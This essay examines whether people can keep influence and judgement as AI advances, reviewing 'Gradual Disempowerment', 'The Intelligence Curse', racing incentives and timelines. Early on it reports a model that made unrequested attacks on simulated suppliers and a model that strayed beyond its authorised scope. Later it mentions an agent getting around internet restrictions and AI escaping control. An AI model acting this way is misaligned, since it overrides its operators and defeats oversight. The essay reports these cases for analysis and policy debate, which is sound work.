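People can still stop an attack that needs their approval. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, fake identities pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer rejected it. A single refusal isn't enough to tell how often this safeguard would work. The institute also tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model completed unrequested attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs.

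A similar pressure campaign worked on a real maintainer. Someone spent more than two years earning the trust of the volunteer who ran XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, while apparently fake accounts complained that he was too slow. He gave the newcomer control, and the newcomer added a hidden way into other people's computers. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, investigated, and found the hidden access before most systems had installed the new version. Freund was curious and skilled enough to catch the problem after an earlier human check had failed, but people can't rely on such luck, since no one had assigned him to look for it.

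OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, at least for now, is the clearest recent example of people stopping a release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October launch after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The decision followed months of embarrassing incidents, so it doesn't show that unusually good thinking was responsible. A company can also still run an unreleased model internally, and the Hugging Face attack began inside a test. A decision about release comes too late to prevent damage that a system does during training or testing.

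### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that might never present anyone with a single dangerous request to refuse. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought.
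2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for that work and thought.
3. Companies and governments that keep people involved fall behind those that don't.
4. As these systems need people less, they respond less to what people want.
5. Losses in one system spread to others. For example, companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People eventually lose the power to correct the course, and perhaps even to secure food and shelter.

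Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so they have reason to educate citizens and listen to them. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI generated the revenue and controlled the weapons, governments could lose much of their reason to respect election results, even if citizens could still vote.

People might notice this and still struggle to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a government that taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs. The payments would solve an economic problem, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Life might also improve for a long time, with rising incomes, less crime and better public services.

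The process could also undermine efforts to preserve human thinking. If a hospital expects AI agents to take over database work in three years, it has little reason to train a new engineer, and a student has little reason to learn the job. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it could lead people to lose skills before AI can do the work.

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes remedies that include measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, speeding up democratic processes and giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests. The paper predicts that limits on AI will work mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade a rule the more money it costs them. It also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of influence.

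### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on incentives. Drago and Laine expect automation to move up the corporate hierarchy, which they call "pyramid replacement". A company first hires fewer beginners because AI does their work more cheaply. It then stops hiring them, lays off junior staff and replaces managers. Eventually only the top executives remain, and some companies may replace them too. They acknowledge that the last stage is speculative, and that regulation, unions and caution could slow the others.

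They also argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. A government that taxes wages gains by building schools and roads. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would gain less from them. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to pay them.

Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. When a ruler can live off oil, an educated population is an expense and possibly a threat. AI could be worse because it wouldn't run out and could replace the officials and soldiers an oil state still needs.

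Oil wealth doesn't produce the same outcome everywhere, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had long-ruling autocrats and similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. One explanation is that the threat of revolt pushed Oman's rulers to share the money. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. Norway saved much of its oil money for the public, but it had a strong democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. If AI follows the same pattern, countries need to build good institutions before AI replaces most labour.

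### Clear thinking without bargaining power

Both arguments give people a reason to stay capable. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. They suggest that long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might keep people useful for years. Each extra year would give people more time to pass laws while governments still needed their work and taxes.

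But ability preserves influence only while someone needs it. The hospital engineer can refuse to approve a plan today because her employer can't safely run the agent without her. If the agent became more reliable alone, the hospital could fire her for refusing and lose nothing, even if she understood the situation and argued her objection as well as before.

Pensioners show that influence doesn't always come from work. Few have jobs, yet politicians court them because they vote, own property and have families who care about them. Laws and affection can therefore protect people whom the economy doesn't need. A defender of the intelligence curse could reply that pensioners live in states that still need other people's labour. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when a government needs almost no one's labour.

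Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats technology as the driving force. The paper includes feedback that makes the danger worse, Jedlička argues, but leaves out feedback that limits it, such as changes in public opinion and organised resistance through strikes and protests. Jedlička expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause major social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives, just as fear that a bank will collapse can start a run that makes it collapse.

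The objection makes a steady, unopposed loss of human power less likely. It is also good news for those who want to preserve human thinking, because people have to understand what they might lose before they can organise to keep it. But Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to overcome the resistance. Conflict could also make matters worse, for example if a frightened government automated its army faster.

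Other critics doubt that people would lose power this way. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated, since people who owned shares in AI companies, for instance, could grow rich without working. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply that England's landowners were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* expects power to pass to a few people or to plainly misaligned AI systems, rather than drift gradually away from humanity as a whole. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* argues that any AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to escape control.

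A more hopeful reply is that people with faithful AI advisers could ask where a policy would lead and change course. This would help people recognize the danger, but a company that learned it was in a ruinous race might still be unable to leave the race on its own.

### Knowing better and racing anyway

Suppose five companies each know that releasing a new system would add two percentage points to a risk of catastrophe that everyone shares. If all five go ahead, the risk is 10%. If one holds back, it loses its customers and the risk falls only to 8%, or not at all if those customers move to a more reckless rival. All five chief executives might release their systems even though they might all prefer that nobody did. Teaching them more about the danger wouldn't solve the problem, because they already understand it.

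thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects the same at every level of society, with those who hand more control to AI beating those who hand over less. Countries face this pressure too. If only some of them limited AI, Kulveit and colleagues warn, the most powerful economies might end up being those whose citizens had lost the most influence.

AI companies have behaved inconsistently under this pressure. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. By late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions. The failure of the 2023 pause letter no longer proves that companies won't stop. But OpenAI was responding to an incident with its own system, which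 is easier to justify to investors than pausing because of a forecast.

A binding agreement with inspections would change the incentives, since a company that held back could trust its rivals to do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so a company could still gain an advantage by breaking it.

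In 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals responsible. Relatively few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were feasible. Coordinating on AI is harder because AI is far more profitable and a rival's progress is harder to observe. People who think well can devise inspection methods and terms that rivals will accept, but governments must also be willing to enforce them.

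### The time available

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In May and June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. The table compares that pace with some ways of improving human judgement.

| Measure | Time needed | Doublings at that pace |
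|---|---|---|
| Warning people, or giving them a short course | Up to an hour | 0 |
| Testing whether practice keeps workers skilled | 3 years | 9 |
| The EU's duty of human oversight, from proposal in 2021 to first application in 2027 | 6 years 7 months | About 20 |
| Educating a child from age 6 to 18 | 12 years | 36 |

Nine doublings would multiply task length by 512. Nobody can safely extend the trend that far, and METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. Even if progress slowed by half, AI would change greatly while legislators debated a single law.

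How much this matters depends on when the danger arrives. Krueger (2026), who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects AI to surpass people in every area by about 2031 unless people change course. A child who starts school in 2027 would then be about ten. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in June 2026, the median expert forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The same child would then be almost 30. School reform could help only on the second timetable, and biological enhancement would take longer than school reform.

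Krueger argues that other efforts to make people resilient are meaningless if humanity goes extinct, and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. But people would have to propose the ban, vote for it, inspect data centres and keep enforcing it when a rival seemed to be cheating. A government could train the officials and inspectors within months. The public would mainly need to understand the danger well enough to support them. If the ban held, slower measures such as better schools would have time to work.
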